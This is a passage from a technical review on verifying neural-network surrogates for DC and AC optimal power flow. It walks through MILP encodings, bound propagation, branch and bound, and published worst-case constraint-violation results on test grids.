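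In a deeper network, the method works backwards from the output. It replaces the last layer of ReLUs with lines, substitutes the linear formula for their inputs, and repeats until only the network's input remains. It also needs l and u for every hidden unit, which it can compute by treating each unit as the output. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. Giraud and colleagues use this speed to include the bounds in the training objective, so that the network learns to keep its certified worst case small.

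### An exact answer with binary variables

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU exactly. For a unit with input z between l and u and output y, Tjeng and colleagues add one variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

These inequalities allow exactly the two states of a ReLU. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first then requires z to be at least zero. If a is 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z to be at most zero.

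With every unit written this way, the solver maximises the margin over the input, the unit outputs and the binary variables together. DC-OPF suits this method because everything after the network is linear, including the output of the slack generator and the line flows. The nonlinear equations of AC-OPF do not fit so easily (section 5). The toy network has two binary variables and so four combinations:

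| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs allowed | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | s ≤ 1.8 | −0.1 |
| Active | Inactive | 1.8 ≤ s ≤ 1.9 | 0.15 |
| Active | Active | s ≥ 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Inactive | Active | None | – |

The largest margin is 0.2, and the solver also returns the input that produces it. A negative largest margin is worth reporting as is, because it shows how much room remains before the constraint is violated. For example, on the smaller domain where each input goes only up to 0.9, the worst-case violation is zero and the largest margin is −0.1.

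An engineer can solve one MILP per limit or find the worst limit in a single run. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, use a single run by adding layers to the network. The larger of two numbers p and q equals p + ReLU(q − p), so a tree of extra ReLUs can output the largest of all the margins. Each comparison takes one ReLU, so a grid with 186 lines, which has 372 flow limits counting both directions, needs 371 extra ReLUs.

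The number of combinations doubles with every ReLU. Venzke and colleagues use three hidden layers of 50 units, which allows up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵. Most of these never need to be checked, partly because many units have only one possible state. If a proof shows that l is at least zero, the unit is always active and passes its input on. If u is at most zero, the unit always outputs zero. In either case the unit is stable and needs no binary variable. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

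Tjeng and colleagues verified image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but proxies of that size may still be too large to verify. Each of their proofs covers only small changes to one image, and most ReLUs keep the same state over such a small region. A proof for a proxy has to cover the whole input domain, where many more ReLUs can switch state.

### Why the bounds on each unit matter

The four inequalities are correct for any l and u that enclose the unit's true range, but the solver's speed depends on how tightly they enclose it. Solvers begin by letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into an ordinary linear program. For a single unit, this allows any output between the ReLU and the upper line used by CROWN. With the true ranges for the toy network, the linear program gives an upper bound of 0.33, the same as α-CROWN. With −10 and 10 as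 the range of both units, it gives 10.05. The MILP's final answer is 0.2 in both cases, but the solver starts from a much looser bound with the wider range.

The linear program's solution also includes an input that may cause a large violation. In the toy network, this input is s = 1.9, where the linear program sets the first unit's output to 0.19 instead of the true 0.1. Running the network at s = 1.9 gives a violation of 0.15. Solving one linear program and running the network once therefore shows that the worst case is between 0.15 and 0.33.

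Tight bounds take time to compute. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and solve linear programs only for units whose state the intervals don't determine. On one classifier of handwritten digits, this took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 seconds using linear programs from the start. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed bounds for all possible images instead of the small region in question. Venzke and colleagues spent more time on bounds (3.4 minutes on average) than on solving for the worst violations (1.4 minutes). Chen and colleagues also tighten the bounds by optimisation before they check how far a proxy's cost can be from the optimum, and allow the solver up to six hours.

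Training also affects how hard the proof is. Xiao and colleagues started with a digit classifier for which the solver could prove only 19% of cases within an hour each. After they trained the network to use fewer and smaller weights and set the smallest to zero, the solver proved 89% within two minutes each. Venzke and colleagues also set 80% of the weights to zero during training. This doesn't weaken the proof, because they verify the same network that they trained.

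Very loose bounds can also cause numerical errors. Solvers usually accept a binary variable as zero if it is within about 10⁻⁵ of zero. With u = 0.2, an "inactive" unit could output 0.000002, which hardly matters, but with u = 100,000 it could output 1.

Bounds that are too tight are worse, because they exclude real inputs. Setting u = 0.05 instead of 0.2 for the first unit of the toy network makes the inequalities rule out every input with s above 1.85. The solver then reports a worst case of 0.025 and a gap of zero.

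### Branch and bound

MILP solvers and the best specialised verifiers both use branch and bound. They split the problem into parts, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and discard any part whose bound is no higher than the worst violation already found. They repeat this on the remaining parts until none are left or time runs out.

One split is enough for the toy network. Suppose gradient search has already found 0.2 at (1, 1), and the verifier splits on the state of the first ReLU:

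- **Active, so s ≥ 1.8.** The first unit outputs exactly s − 1.8 and needs no upper line. With slope 1 for the second unit, the linear bound on the output is 0.5s + 0.2, which is at most 1.2. The upper bound on the violation is 0.2.
- **Inactive, so s ≤ 1.8.** The second unit must be inactive too, and the output is 0.5s, which is at most 0.9. There is no violation.

The larger of the two bounds is 0.2, which a real input reaches, so the answer is exact.

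The second branch depends on the condition s ≤ 1.8, which plain CROWN cannot use because it works on a box. There s could still be 2, and the bound on the output would be 1.0 instead of 0.9. The program α,β-CROWN, which according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2024, handles this with a multiplier β. Inside the branch, 1.8 − s is never negative, so adding β(1.8 − s) for any β ≥ 0 keeps the upper bound valid:

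f(x) ≤ 0.5s + β(1.8 − s).

With β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.9, the true maximum of the branch, for every s. The program adjusts α and β by gradient steps instead of solving a linear program for each branch, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of branches at once.

A verifier can split the input domain instead of the units. Halving the range of x₁ and then of x₂ leaves only one quarter of the square to search, the one next to (1, 1). Three such rounds, six splits in all, lower the upper bound from 0.33 to 0.31, 0.27 and then 0.20. This works well when there are only a few inputs, as in many control problems. For a grid with 99 loads, halving every range once would produce 2⁹⁹ boxes, so splitting on units is usually better.

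Methods also differ in the input domains they accept. Venzke and colleagues' MILP accepts any domain with linear boundaries, such as a box of loads with a cap on total demand, but the version of α,β-CROWN in the tutorial needs a box. Li, Zhong and colleagues get around this by setting out to prove that, for every input in the box, either the input is outside the true domain or the limit holds. Chevalier and colleagues instead give each extra linear condition its own multiplier, used in the same way as β. Ignoring the cap is also sound, but the bound then covers inputs the proxy will never receive. In the toy network, a cap of s ≤ 1.9 would reduce the true worst case from 0.2 to 0.15.

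### From yes-or-no answers to a number

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN are mainly built to check whether a given bound holds, for example whether the violation always stays below 0.3. Giraud and colleagues use these checks in a binary search for the worst-case violation. They keep a lower limit L and an upper limit U and test the midpoint. If the verifier proves that the violation stays below the midpoint, U moves down to it. If it finds a counterexample, L moves up to the violation found there. If it runs out of time, L moves up to the midpoint so that the search can continue.

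After a time-out, L is no longer a lower bound on anything. Suppose the verifier has time for only four input splits per question in the toy network, which gets its upper bound down to 0.27. The search starts with L = 0 and U = 0.33:

1. Is the violation at most 0.165? No: (1, 1) is a counterexample, so L becomes 0.2.
2. Is it at most 0.265? The time runs out, so L becomes 0.265.
3. Is it at most 0.2975? Yes, so U becomes 0.2975.

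Further questions narrow the interval to around 0.27. U is still a valid certified upper bound, but the true value of 0.2 is now outside the interval. The final L and the width of the interval are meaningless if any question timed out, so an evaluation that uses this procedure should report U along with the worst violation found at an actual input.

*E-Globe* searches for worse inputs to raise the lower bound and tightens the upper bound in the same branching process. It can stop when the two bounds are within a chosen distance ε. The resulting interval contains the true value and is often all that an engineer needs.

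### A false certificate

A solver's proof applies to the network that the MILP describes. If the MILP leaves out part of the real network's behaviour, the solver can report a gap of zero and its result can still be wrong for the proxy.

Suppose an analyst has 100 random inputs for the toy network and none has s above 1.8, which happens with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. The first ReLU is inactive on all of them, so the analyst sets its binary variable to zero to save time. This fixes the unit's output at zero, but the model still contains the inequality y ≥ z, which now requires s − 1.8 ≤ 0. The solver therefore searches only inputs with s ≤ 1.8. It finds a largest output of 0.9 and reports a worst-case violation of zero, with no warning that the corner is missing.

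If the analyst instead deletes the unit from the model together with its inequalities, the solver searches the whole domain but analyses a different network. The error can then go either way:

| Unit assumed inactive | Binary variable set to zero | Unit deleted from the model | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Venzke and colleagues, who introduced worst-case guarantees for OPF proxies, fixed every unit that was "always active or always inactive on both the training and test set". On average, they fixed 17.1% of units as active and 39.4% as inactive, or about 85 of the 150. They describe no proof that these units keep the same state in the rest of the domain.

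They credit the idea to Xiao and colleagues, who define a stable unit more strictly, as one whose state stays the same over the entire set of allowed inputs. The verifier establishes this with proved bounds. In a separate step, Xiao and colleagues use data to remove units that rarely change state on the training images. They remove these units from the network itself before verification, so the solver and the user have the same network and the proof applies to it.

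As described, the proofs of Venzke and colleagues cover only the inputs at which all the fixed units behave as they did on the data. If fixing a unit meant setting its binary variable, as in the third column from the right of the table above, every solution the solver returns is still a real run of the network, and the region it searches includes all 100,000 samples. Their figures are then valid lower bounds on the worst case and cannot be below the dataset maximum. Their main finding, that the worst case can be many times the dataset maximum (section 4), would still hold, because the true ratio would be at least as large. But the figures would not be upper bounds, which a guarantee requires. This most affects their certificate that one proxy never overloads a line, because a lower bound of zero does not rule out an overload.

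The fixed units may all have been stable, in which case the published guarantees are correct. However, the size of the dataset is not good evidence for this. Random sampling almost never reaches the worst combinations of loads (section 2), so a unit that switches only there looks stable in any dataset of realistic size.

A unit that looks inactive can be fixed only if the largest value its input can take over the whole domain is zero or less. A unit that looks active can be fixed only if the smallest value is zero or more. The check should start with the first layer and rely only on units whose state is already proved, because an unproved assumption in one layer makes the bounds in later layers unreliable. If the domain is a box, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first layer. In the toy network, the first unit's input can reach 0.2, so the unit fails the check and has to keep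 its binary variable.

Alternatively, the analyst can remove the unit from the proxy as well, as Xiao and colleagues do. The toy network without its first ReLU never outputs more than 0.95, so a reported worst case of zero would be correct, but the analyst would have to test the new network's accuracy again.

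## How much larger is the worst case in tests on linear grid models?

Venzke and colleagues published the first measurements in 2020. They trained five proxy networks for each of seven grids with 9 to 300 buses, using the load range, network size and 100,000 samples described earlier. For each grid, they compared the average violation on test samples, the dataset maximum, and the worst case that a MILP solver found over the whole domain. The table gives their results in megawatts, averaged over the five networks.

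| Buses | Generators: test average | Generators: dataset maximum | Generators: worst case | Lines: test average | Lines: dataset maximum | Lines: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 1.02 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
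| 162 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 2.07 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation was 8.2 MW in the average test case, 149 MW in the worst of the 100,000 samples, and 998 MW, or 23.5% of the grid's maximum load, in the computed worst case. The mean error in generator output was only 0.31% of the generators' ranges, which most readers would take as a sign of a good proxy.

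Over all grids and both kinds of limit, the worst case averaged 6.7 times the dataset maximum. The ratio of 32.7 for the lines of the 118-bus grid pulls this average up. Without it, the average is 4.6, and the median of all 13 ratios is 5.2. For generator limits, the ratio rises with each increase in grid size, from 1.1 to 7.7, roughly as the sum-of-errors model in section 2 predicts. The ratios for line limits show no such trend.

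The dataset maximum can also rank proxies in the wrong order. The largest line overload in the samples was 15.6 MW on the 118-bus grid and 37.2 MW on the 39-bus grid, but the worst-case overload was more than four times as large on the 118-bus grid as on the 39-bus grid.

For the 57-bus grid, Venzke and colleagues report a certificate that no input in the domain overloads a line. The caveat in section 3 about ReLUs fixed from data applies to this certificate and to the other worst-case figures. The table gives means, so individual networks may have been worse.

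### Could the grid have served the worst inputs at all?

The calculation behind the table does not require that a feasible dispatch exists. Some of the worst inputs could therefore be loads that no dispatch can serve within the limits, and violations on those loads should not count against the proxy.

A second calculation in the same study mostly resolves this objection. Venzke and colleagues computed the largest distance between a generator's predicted and optimal output, as a share of the generator's range. The MILP for this calculation includes the optimality conditions of DC-OPF, so it covers only inputs that have an optimal solution. On the 118-bus grid, the largest distance was 35% in the dataset and 266% in the worst case. The optimal output always lies within the generator's range, so a prediction 2.66 ranges away must be at least 1.66 ranges outside the limits. The proxy can therefore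 violate generator limits by a wide margin even at loads that the grid could have served.

The worst-case excess cost on this grid was only 1.6% of the generation cost at full load. A test that measured only cost would have missed the constraint violations, even if it had searched the whole domain.

These calculations are harder than those for violations because the optimality conditions add binary variables. They took 25.6 minutes on average for the 118-bus grid, and the solver did not finish within three hours on the two larger grids.

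### Where the worst inputs lie

In 18 of the 35 trained networks, the worst generator violation was at the slack generator, compared with about 7 expected if every generator had been equally likely. In 24 of the 35 networks, the worst line violation was on a line connected directly to the slack bus. Much of the worst case therefore comes from leaving the whole mismatch to one generator. Some repair layers spread the mismatch over many generators instead (section 6).

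Venzke and colleagues recomputed the worst case on a smaller domain, without retraining the networks, to locate the worst inputs. When they cut 8 percentage points from each end of every load's range, leaving each load between 68% and 92% of its maximum, all the worst-case figures for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell below 20% of their original size. The worst inputs must therefore lie near the edge of the original domain, because a worst input inside the smaller domain would have left that worst case unchanged.

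When a grid has many loads, almost every random sample is "near the edge" in the sense that some loads are near the ends of their ranges. A single random load falls between 68% and 92% with probability 0.6, so all 99 loads of the 118-bus grid do so with probability 0.6⁹⁹, or about 10⁻²². Almost certainly, none of the 100,000 samples was inside the smaller box. Most of the samples were still harmless. The worst inputs differ because a great many loads are near the ends of their ranges at once, in a combination that makes the network's errors add up.

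Part of the fall in the worst case comes from cutting each range to 60% of its width, which would also reduce an error that is linear in the loads to 60% of its size. The rest must come from safety margins, which absorb a smaller error completely, or from networks that perform worse near the edge of the ranges than in the middle.

Venzke and colleagues conclude from this test that engineers should train the network on a larger domain than the one on which they will use it. This takes little extra effort and works with any training method. But to use a proxy at loads between 60% and 100%, with the same ratio between the two domains as in the test, an engineer would have to train it between about 47% and 113%. Above 100%, DC-OPF often has no feasible solution, so many of those inputs have no correct answer to train on. The alternative is to train up to 100% and use the proxy only up to 92%,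 but then operators could not use it at peak load, when they have the least room for error.

### Grids with up to 2,869 buses

The 2020 method becomes slow on large grids, mainly because the bounds on each ReLU are too loose. In *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024) tightened the bounds with α,β-CROWN and ran a gradient search first to give the MILP solver a bad input to start from. They tested four grids with 300 to 2,869 buses, again with loads between 60% and 100%, but with only 10,000 samples per grid. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 units, or 100 units for the largest grid.

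These proxies also clip each predicted output to the generator's limits, using two extra ReLUs per generator that the MILP can represent exactly. Clipping makes generator violations impossible, but the predictions can still be wrong. If a generator should run at 130 MW and the network's raw output is 300 MW, clipping to a maximum of 200 MW still leaves 70 MW too much power on the grid. These proxies have no slack generator to take up the difference, so the error appears in the power balance. A study that measured only generator violations would have found none for any of the four proxies.

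The table gives three lower bounds on the worst case, followed by the upper bound the solver proved within five hours. It gives imbalance as a percentage of maximum total load and overload as a percentage of the line's capacity.

| Buses | Measure | Dataset maximum | Gradient search | Best MILP solution | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Imbalance | 6.24 | 13.64 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
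| 793 | Imbalance | 8.68 | 28.89 | 29.71 | 61.76 |
| 1,354 | Imbalance | 24.48 | 24.67 | 24.69 | 24.69 |
| 2,869 | Imbalance | 11.91 | 23.00 | 23.01 | 77.75 |
| 300 | Overload | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 793 | Overload | 20.87 | 35.34 | 36.16 | 64.27 |
| 1,354 | Overload | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2,869 | Overload | 17.02 | 41.64 | 42.45 | 123.54 |

The average imbalance on the test samples was between 0.16% and 0.27% on all four grids. On the 300-bus grid, the worst-case imbalance was 14.39%, or about 3,400 MW. The 2020 study, which did not clip, found a worst generator violation of about 3,700 MW on a grid of the same size. The two figures come from different networks, but they suggest that clipping moved the error from the generator limits to the power balance without making it much smaller.

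On the 793-bus grid, the true worst-case imbalance is between 29.7% and 61.8% of maximum load (about 3,900 to 8,200 MW). That is between 3.4 and 7.1 times the dataset maximum. On the largest grid, the ratio is between 1.9 and 6.5.

Nellikkath and colleagues calculate line flows, and therefore overloads, from the proxy's unbalanced dispatch. A real grid can't run with generation 14% away from demand, so other generators would have to make up the difference, and the flows would change depending on which ones did. The zero overload in the 300-bus row therefore applies to the dispatch as predicted, before balancing.

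### When the samples had nearly found the worst case

On the 1,354-bus grid, the dataset maximum was 24.48% and the exact worst case was 24.69%. So random samples can come very close to the worst case even with 674 loads, which we would not expect from the sum-of-errors model.

The average imbalance on this grid was 0.16%, so the dataset maximum was about 150 times the average. On the other three grids, the maximum was between 27 and 57 times the average. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, the largest of 10,000 would be only about five times their average size, so the errors are evidently small in most cases and very large in a few. On the 1,354-bus grid, at least one sample apparently fell in the worst region. Clipping may have made this more likely, because the imbalance cannot grow much further once the affected generators have reached their limits, and a whole region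 of inputs can then have almost the same error. Nellikkath and colleagues do not explain the result.

Sampling is not enough, even on grids where the dataset maximum is close to the worst case. Before the MILP solver had finished, nothing distinguished this grid's dataset maximum from the one on the 793-bus grid, where the worst case is at least 3.4 times as large.

### How close gradient search comes

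Nellikkath and colleagues started the gradient search from the fifty worst inputs in the dataset. The search found violations about twice the dataset maximum on the 300- and 2,869-bus grids and more than three times the maximum on the 793-bus grid.

No final MILP solution is more than 0.82 percentage points above the gradient search result. On the 793- and 2,869-bus grids, this is only weak evidence that the gradient search came close to the true worst case, because the solver started from the inputs that the search had found and may have failed to improve on them in five hours. The upper bounds for these grids are still between 1.8 and 3.4 times as large as the best solution.

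The search can be tested fairly only where the two bounds meet, which happens in four cases. Three of these are little use as tests, because the 300-bus grid had no overloads to find and the dataset had already nearly reached the worst case for both measures on the 1,354-bus grid. In the fourth, the search raised the imbalance on the 300-bus grid from 6.24% to 13.64%, or 95% of the exact value. This is encouraging for a method that needs so little computation, but the result comes from one network on one grid.

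### What the upper bound depends on

A certified upper bound depends on the verification method as well as the proxy. For the same network on the 300-bus grid, the solver's upper bound on the imbalance after five hours was 41.3% when the bounds on each ReLU came from intervals, 31.3% when they came from small MILPs, and 14.39% when they came from α,β-CROWN. The last figure is the exact worst case, so the first is nearly three times the true value.

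Grid size is also a poor predictor of how long the proof takes. With the α,β-CROWN bounds, the solver needed 7,595 seconds for the imbalance on the 300-bus grid and only 147 seconds on the 1,354-bus grid. It did not finish on the 793-bus grid, whose network has the same number of hidden units.

Specialised verifiers can also replace the MILP solver. Chevalier and colleagues trained a network with 10 layers and 1,000 ReLUs for a 300-bus grid, let each load vary by 25% either way, and checked 68 generator limits at once. The network failed at the real limits and when they were raised by 10%, but passed when they were raised by 20%, so the worst violation is between 10% and 20% of a generator's limit. The verifier α,β-CROWN took 18 seconds for the final proof, while the commercial solver Gurobi had not finished after an hour.

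In the same study, the problem becomes much harder when a proxy must also satisfy the "N-1" rule, under which no line may be overloaded if any other single line is lost. Chevalier and colleagues tested this only on a four-bus grid and a neural network with four ReLUs. The other tests in this section cover only the intact grid.

### Does training against violations lower the worst case?

Penalties in training can lower the worst case. In their 2021 study of grids with 39, 118 and 162 buses, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis compared a plain network with networks trained with a penalty for generator violations. One version penalised every departure from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that an optimal DC-OPF solution satisfies. These penalties need no solved examples, so they could be applied at 50,000 additional inputs. With the KKT penalty, the worst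 case was between 60% and 64% lower on all three grids, for both generators and lines.

On the 118-bus grid, adding the KKT penalty raised the average generator violation on test samples from 0.66 to 3.01 MW but lowered the worst case from 572 to 209 MW. Choosing between the two networks by test average would therefore mean picking the one with the much larger worst case.

Some of the improvement may come from selection. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried several penalty weights and kept those with the lowest worst-case generator violation, whereas a plain network has no such weights to choose.

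In their next study, *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) found less benefit from ordinary penalties. A penalty on the average generator violation lowered the worst case by 38% and 28% on grids with 39 and 57 buses, but by only 2% and 6% on grids with 118 and 162 buses. They suggest that with many generators, the violation of any single one has little effect on the training objective.

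They therefore included the worst case in the training objective. During training, a MILP solver finds the input with the worst generator violation. If every ReLU's state is held fixed at that input, the violation has a gradient with respect to the network's weights, which the training step can use to reduce it. They applied this only to the last layer, which had by far the largest influence. Compared with the plain network, the worst case fell by 24% to 79%, and the average error hardly changed. Training took one to two hours instead of three to five minutes.

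A proxy can remain unusable even after a large percentage reduction in its worst-case violation. On the 162-bus grid, the worst case fell by 43%, from 12,202 to 6,985 MW, which is 96% of the grid's maximum load.

A third approach adds the worst inputs to the training data. In *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) paused training every 200 iterations, computed the worst input and sampled 1,000 new points around it. They tested this on proxies for AC-OPF, but only for generator limits, which can be checked without the nonlinear grid equations. The worst-case violation was 31% to 76% lower than with a fixed dataset given 2,000 extra random points. With the fixed dataset, the worst-case violation rose in the later part of training on two of the four grids.

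The plain networks in these studies differ from one another as much as they differ from the improved ones. The table shows their worst-case generator violations in megawatts, for the same grids and range of loads.

| Study | Hidden units | Solved cases for training | 39 buses | 118 buses | 162 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and colleagues, 2020 | 150 | 80,000 | 271 | 998 | 1,563 |
| Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021 | 60 | up to 20,000 | 365 | 572 | 1,725 |
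| Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022 | 45 | 7,000 | 741 | 2,374 | 12,202 |

On the 162-bus grid, the worst case was almost eight times as large in the 2022 study as in the 2020 study. More training data probably explains part of the difference, though the studies also trained their networks in different ways. Comparing mean errors would not have revealed this difference. On the 118-bus grid, the 2022 network had the lowest reported mean error of the three (0.13%, against 0.31% and 0.68%) but the highest worst case, although the studies may have scaled the error differently. A worst-case figure applies to only one trained network, so an engineer who retrains a proxy has to compute it again.

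### Work since 2024

Giraud and colleagues have extended worst-case penalties to AC-OPF, on grids with up to 793 buses (section 5). Some later work uses the same terms for a weaker result. *Worst-Case Guarantees for DNN Based DCOPF Under High RES Penetration* (2025) covers grids with up to 30 buses, and its abstract describes training that minimises the largest deviation between predicted and actual DC-OPF results. This is a sensible objective, but a small deviation on a dataset does not guarantee anything about the rest of the domain.

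Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), two of whom also worked on the 2024 study, say in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* that screening proxies by verifying them in advance takes too much computation and leads to "overly pessimistic conclusions" (section 7). Their system instead checks each answer as it arrives and calls a solver when it cannot prove that the cost is close enough to the optimum. They tested it on grids with up to 9,241 buses, more than three times the size of the largest grid in the 2024 study. The guarantee concerns cost. A repair step enforces the power balance and generator limits, but line overloads are allowed at a high penalty.

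*Loop-OPF* (2026) builds the optimality conditions into the network, which then repeats a calculation until the result stops changing. If the calculation converges, the result is the optimal DC-OPF dispatch, regardless of how well the network was trained. An engineer would then need to know whether and how quickly the calculation converges for every input in the domain, but would not need to bound the violation of a converged answer.

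## What changes when the grid equations are nonlinear?

In DC-OPF, every step from the proxy's output to the violation is linear, so a MILP can represent the whole calculation exactly. In AC-OPF, the violation depends on products and magnitudes of voltages, or on the result of a separate power flow calculation. Most published worst-case figures for AC-OPF are therefore either upper bounds that may be far too high or violations found by a search that may have missed larger ones.

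An alternating voltage has a size and a phase angle, which engineers can also write as two numbers, a real part a and an imaginary part b. The currents in the grid are weighted sums of these numbers, so they are still linear. Power is not. If the current at a bus has parts c and d, then

active power = a·c + b·d,
reactive power = b·c − a·d.

Lower voltage limits apply to the magnitude √(a² + b²), so linear inequalities in a and b cannot represent them exactly. The voltages (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a magnitude of 1 pu, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), has a magnitude of only 0.71 pu, below a typical lower limit of 0.94 pu. Any set of linear inequalities that allows the first two points also allows the third.

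### Predicting set-points or voltages

Giraud and colleagues compare two kinds of AC-OPF proxy. One kind, the set-point proxy, takes the loads and predicts the active power and voltage magnitude of each generator. A power flow solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state. Operators control exactly these set-points, and if the power flow calculation converges, every load receives the power it needs.

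When the grid equations are nonlinear, the power flow solver repeats its calculation until the result stops changing, so bound propagation has no fixed formula to pass through. The bounds cover only the neural network's predictions. They don't cover line flows, reactive power, the voltages at other buses, or the final output of the slack generator, which has to make up for losses and any mismatch in the predictions.

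A voltage proxy predicts a and b at every bus, and all other quantities follow from these by formula. The verifier can then bound every generator, voltage and line limit. When it bounds the flow on a line, it can ignore most of the output layer, because the flow depends only on a and b at the line's two ends. These proxies need no power flow calculation and ran 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional AC-OPF solver, compared with 40 to 140 times for the set-point proxies.

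The predicted voltages imply loads that differ slightly from the real ones. A generator can adjust its output to absorb the difference at its own bus, but a bus with only a load has no such adjustment. On the 793-bus grid, the total active load implied by the ordinary voltage proxy was within 0.8% of the true figure on average because positive and negative errors cancelled, but the average error for an individual load was 10.5%.

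Small voltage errors can also cause large errors in current. For example, on a line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, a voltage error of 0.01 pu causes a current error of about 50 pu (Giraud et al.).

### Bounding a product

The usual way to bound a product is to enclose it between linear functions called McCormick inequalities. Suppose a voltage v lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a current i between 2 and 4. Neither v − 0.9 nor i − 2 can be negative, so their product can't be negative either:

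(v − 0.9)(i − 2) ≥ 0, and therefore v·i ≥ 0.9i + 2v − 1.8.

The right-hand side is linear. Combining the other ends of the ranges in the same way gives three more inequalities:

- v·i ≥ 1.1i + 4v − 4.4
- v·i ≤ 1.1i + 2v − 2.2
- v·i ≤ 0.9i + 4v − 3.6

At v = 1 and i = 3 the true product is 3, and the inequalities allow anything from 2.9 to 3.1. The error of 0.1 is the largest possible for these ranges and equals the product of their widths divided by four. With ranges ten times as wide, 0 to 2 for v and −7 to 13 for i, the inequalities allow anything from −7 to 13 at the same point. The error is now 10, or 100 times as large, so loosening the bounds on voltage and current loosens the bounds on power by much more.

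A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting a range. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two exactly linear pieces, but a product stays curved after any number of splits, so its error shrinks but never disappears. In the example, splitting the voltage range at 1.0 halves the largest error to 0.05.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended branch and bound to products, sines and other nonlinear functions. For each range of a function, their method, GenBaB, looks in advance for the split point that leaves the smallest area between the lines bounding the function above and below, and stores it in a table. On one network built from sine units, the share of cases the verifier could prove rose from 4% to 60%. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Giraud and colleagues use.

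### How far solvers and verifiers get

Adding the AC equations to a MILP turns it into a mixed-integer quadratic problem, which is much harder to solve. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, cite an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload of an AC-OPF proxy on a 39-bus grid. The solver had not finished after five hours, whereas the DC calculations of Venzke and colleagues took minutes on average.

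Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis studied a related problem. They trained small networks, with up to 100 ReLUs, to imitate the power flow equations themselves, and then bounded the largest prediction error. They replaced the exact problem with a semidefinite program, a convex relaxation that covers both the binary variables and the quadratic terms. After each solution, they added the constraints it violated most and solved again, which lowered the bound step by step. They then gave the commercial solver Gurobi the same time on the exact problem and compared the two upper bounds.

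For active power at five buses of a 200-bus grid, Gurobi's upper bound was between 5 and 1,880 times as high as the paper's. Both bounds are correct for the same network, so the choice of method can affect the bound far more than in the DC tests (section 4).

Their method did not always outperform Gurobi. For reactive power on the 118-bus grid, Gurobi's bound was slightly lower on average. On the 57-bus grid, Gurobi was almost 100 times faster at finding exactly how far a network could overestimate the squared voltage at one bus. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis attribute this speed to the quadratic part of the problem, which is convex in this case. The difficulty therefore varies from limit to limit, even within one grid.

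Verifiers have since become much better at small problems. The annual verification competition includes a set of AC-OPF questions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the verifier α,β-CROWN settled 98.6% of them, proving 62 statements and finding counterexamples to 6.

These questions cover far less than the whole input domain. Each is about whether a violation stays below a threshold when the loads change slightly from a single case with a known feasible solution. The designers chose the size of the changes and the thresholds so that a simple gradient search would not find a counterexample. The six counterexamples therefore show that such a search, used alone, can miss violations above the threshold even in a small region.

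### Certified bounds on grids with 57 to 793 buses

Giraud and colleagues computed bounds over the whole domain, in which each active and reactive load varies between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. They trained each proxy on 40,000 cases and tested it on 5,000. For each grid and each kind of proxy, they trained one ordinary network and one with a penalty on its certified worst case.

The penalty uses plain CROWN bounds (section 3). For the voltage proxies, Giraud and colleagues added the penalty in stages. They trained the network without it for the first 50 passes through the training data, then penalised the bounds on voltage and current, and after 300 passes also penalised those on generator power. The order matters because tighter ranges for voltage and current also tighten the McCormick inequalities for power.

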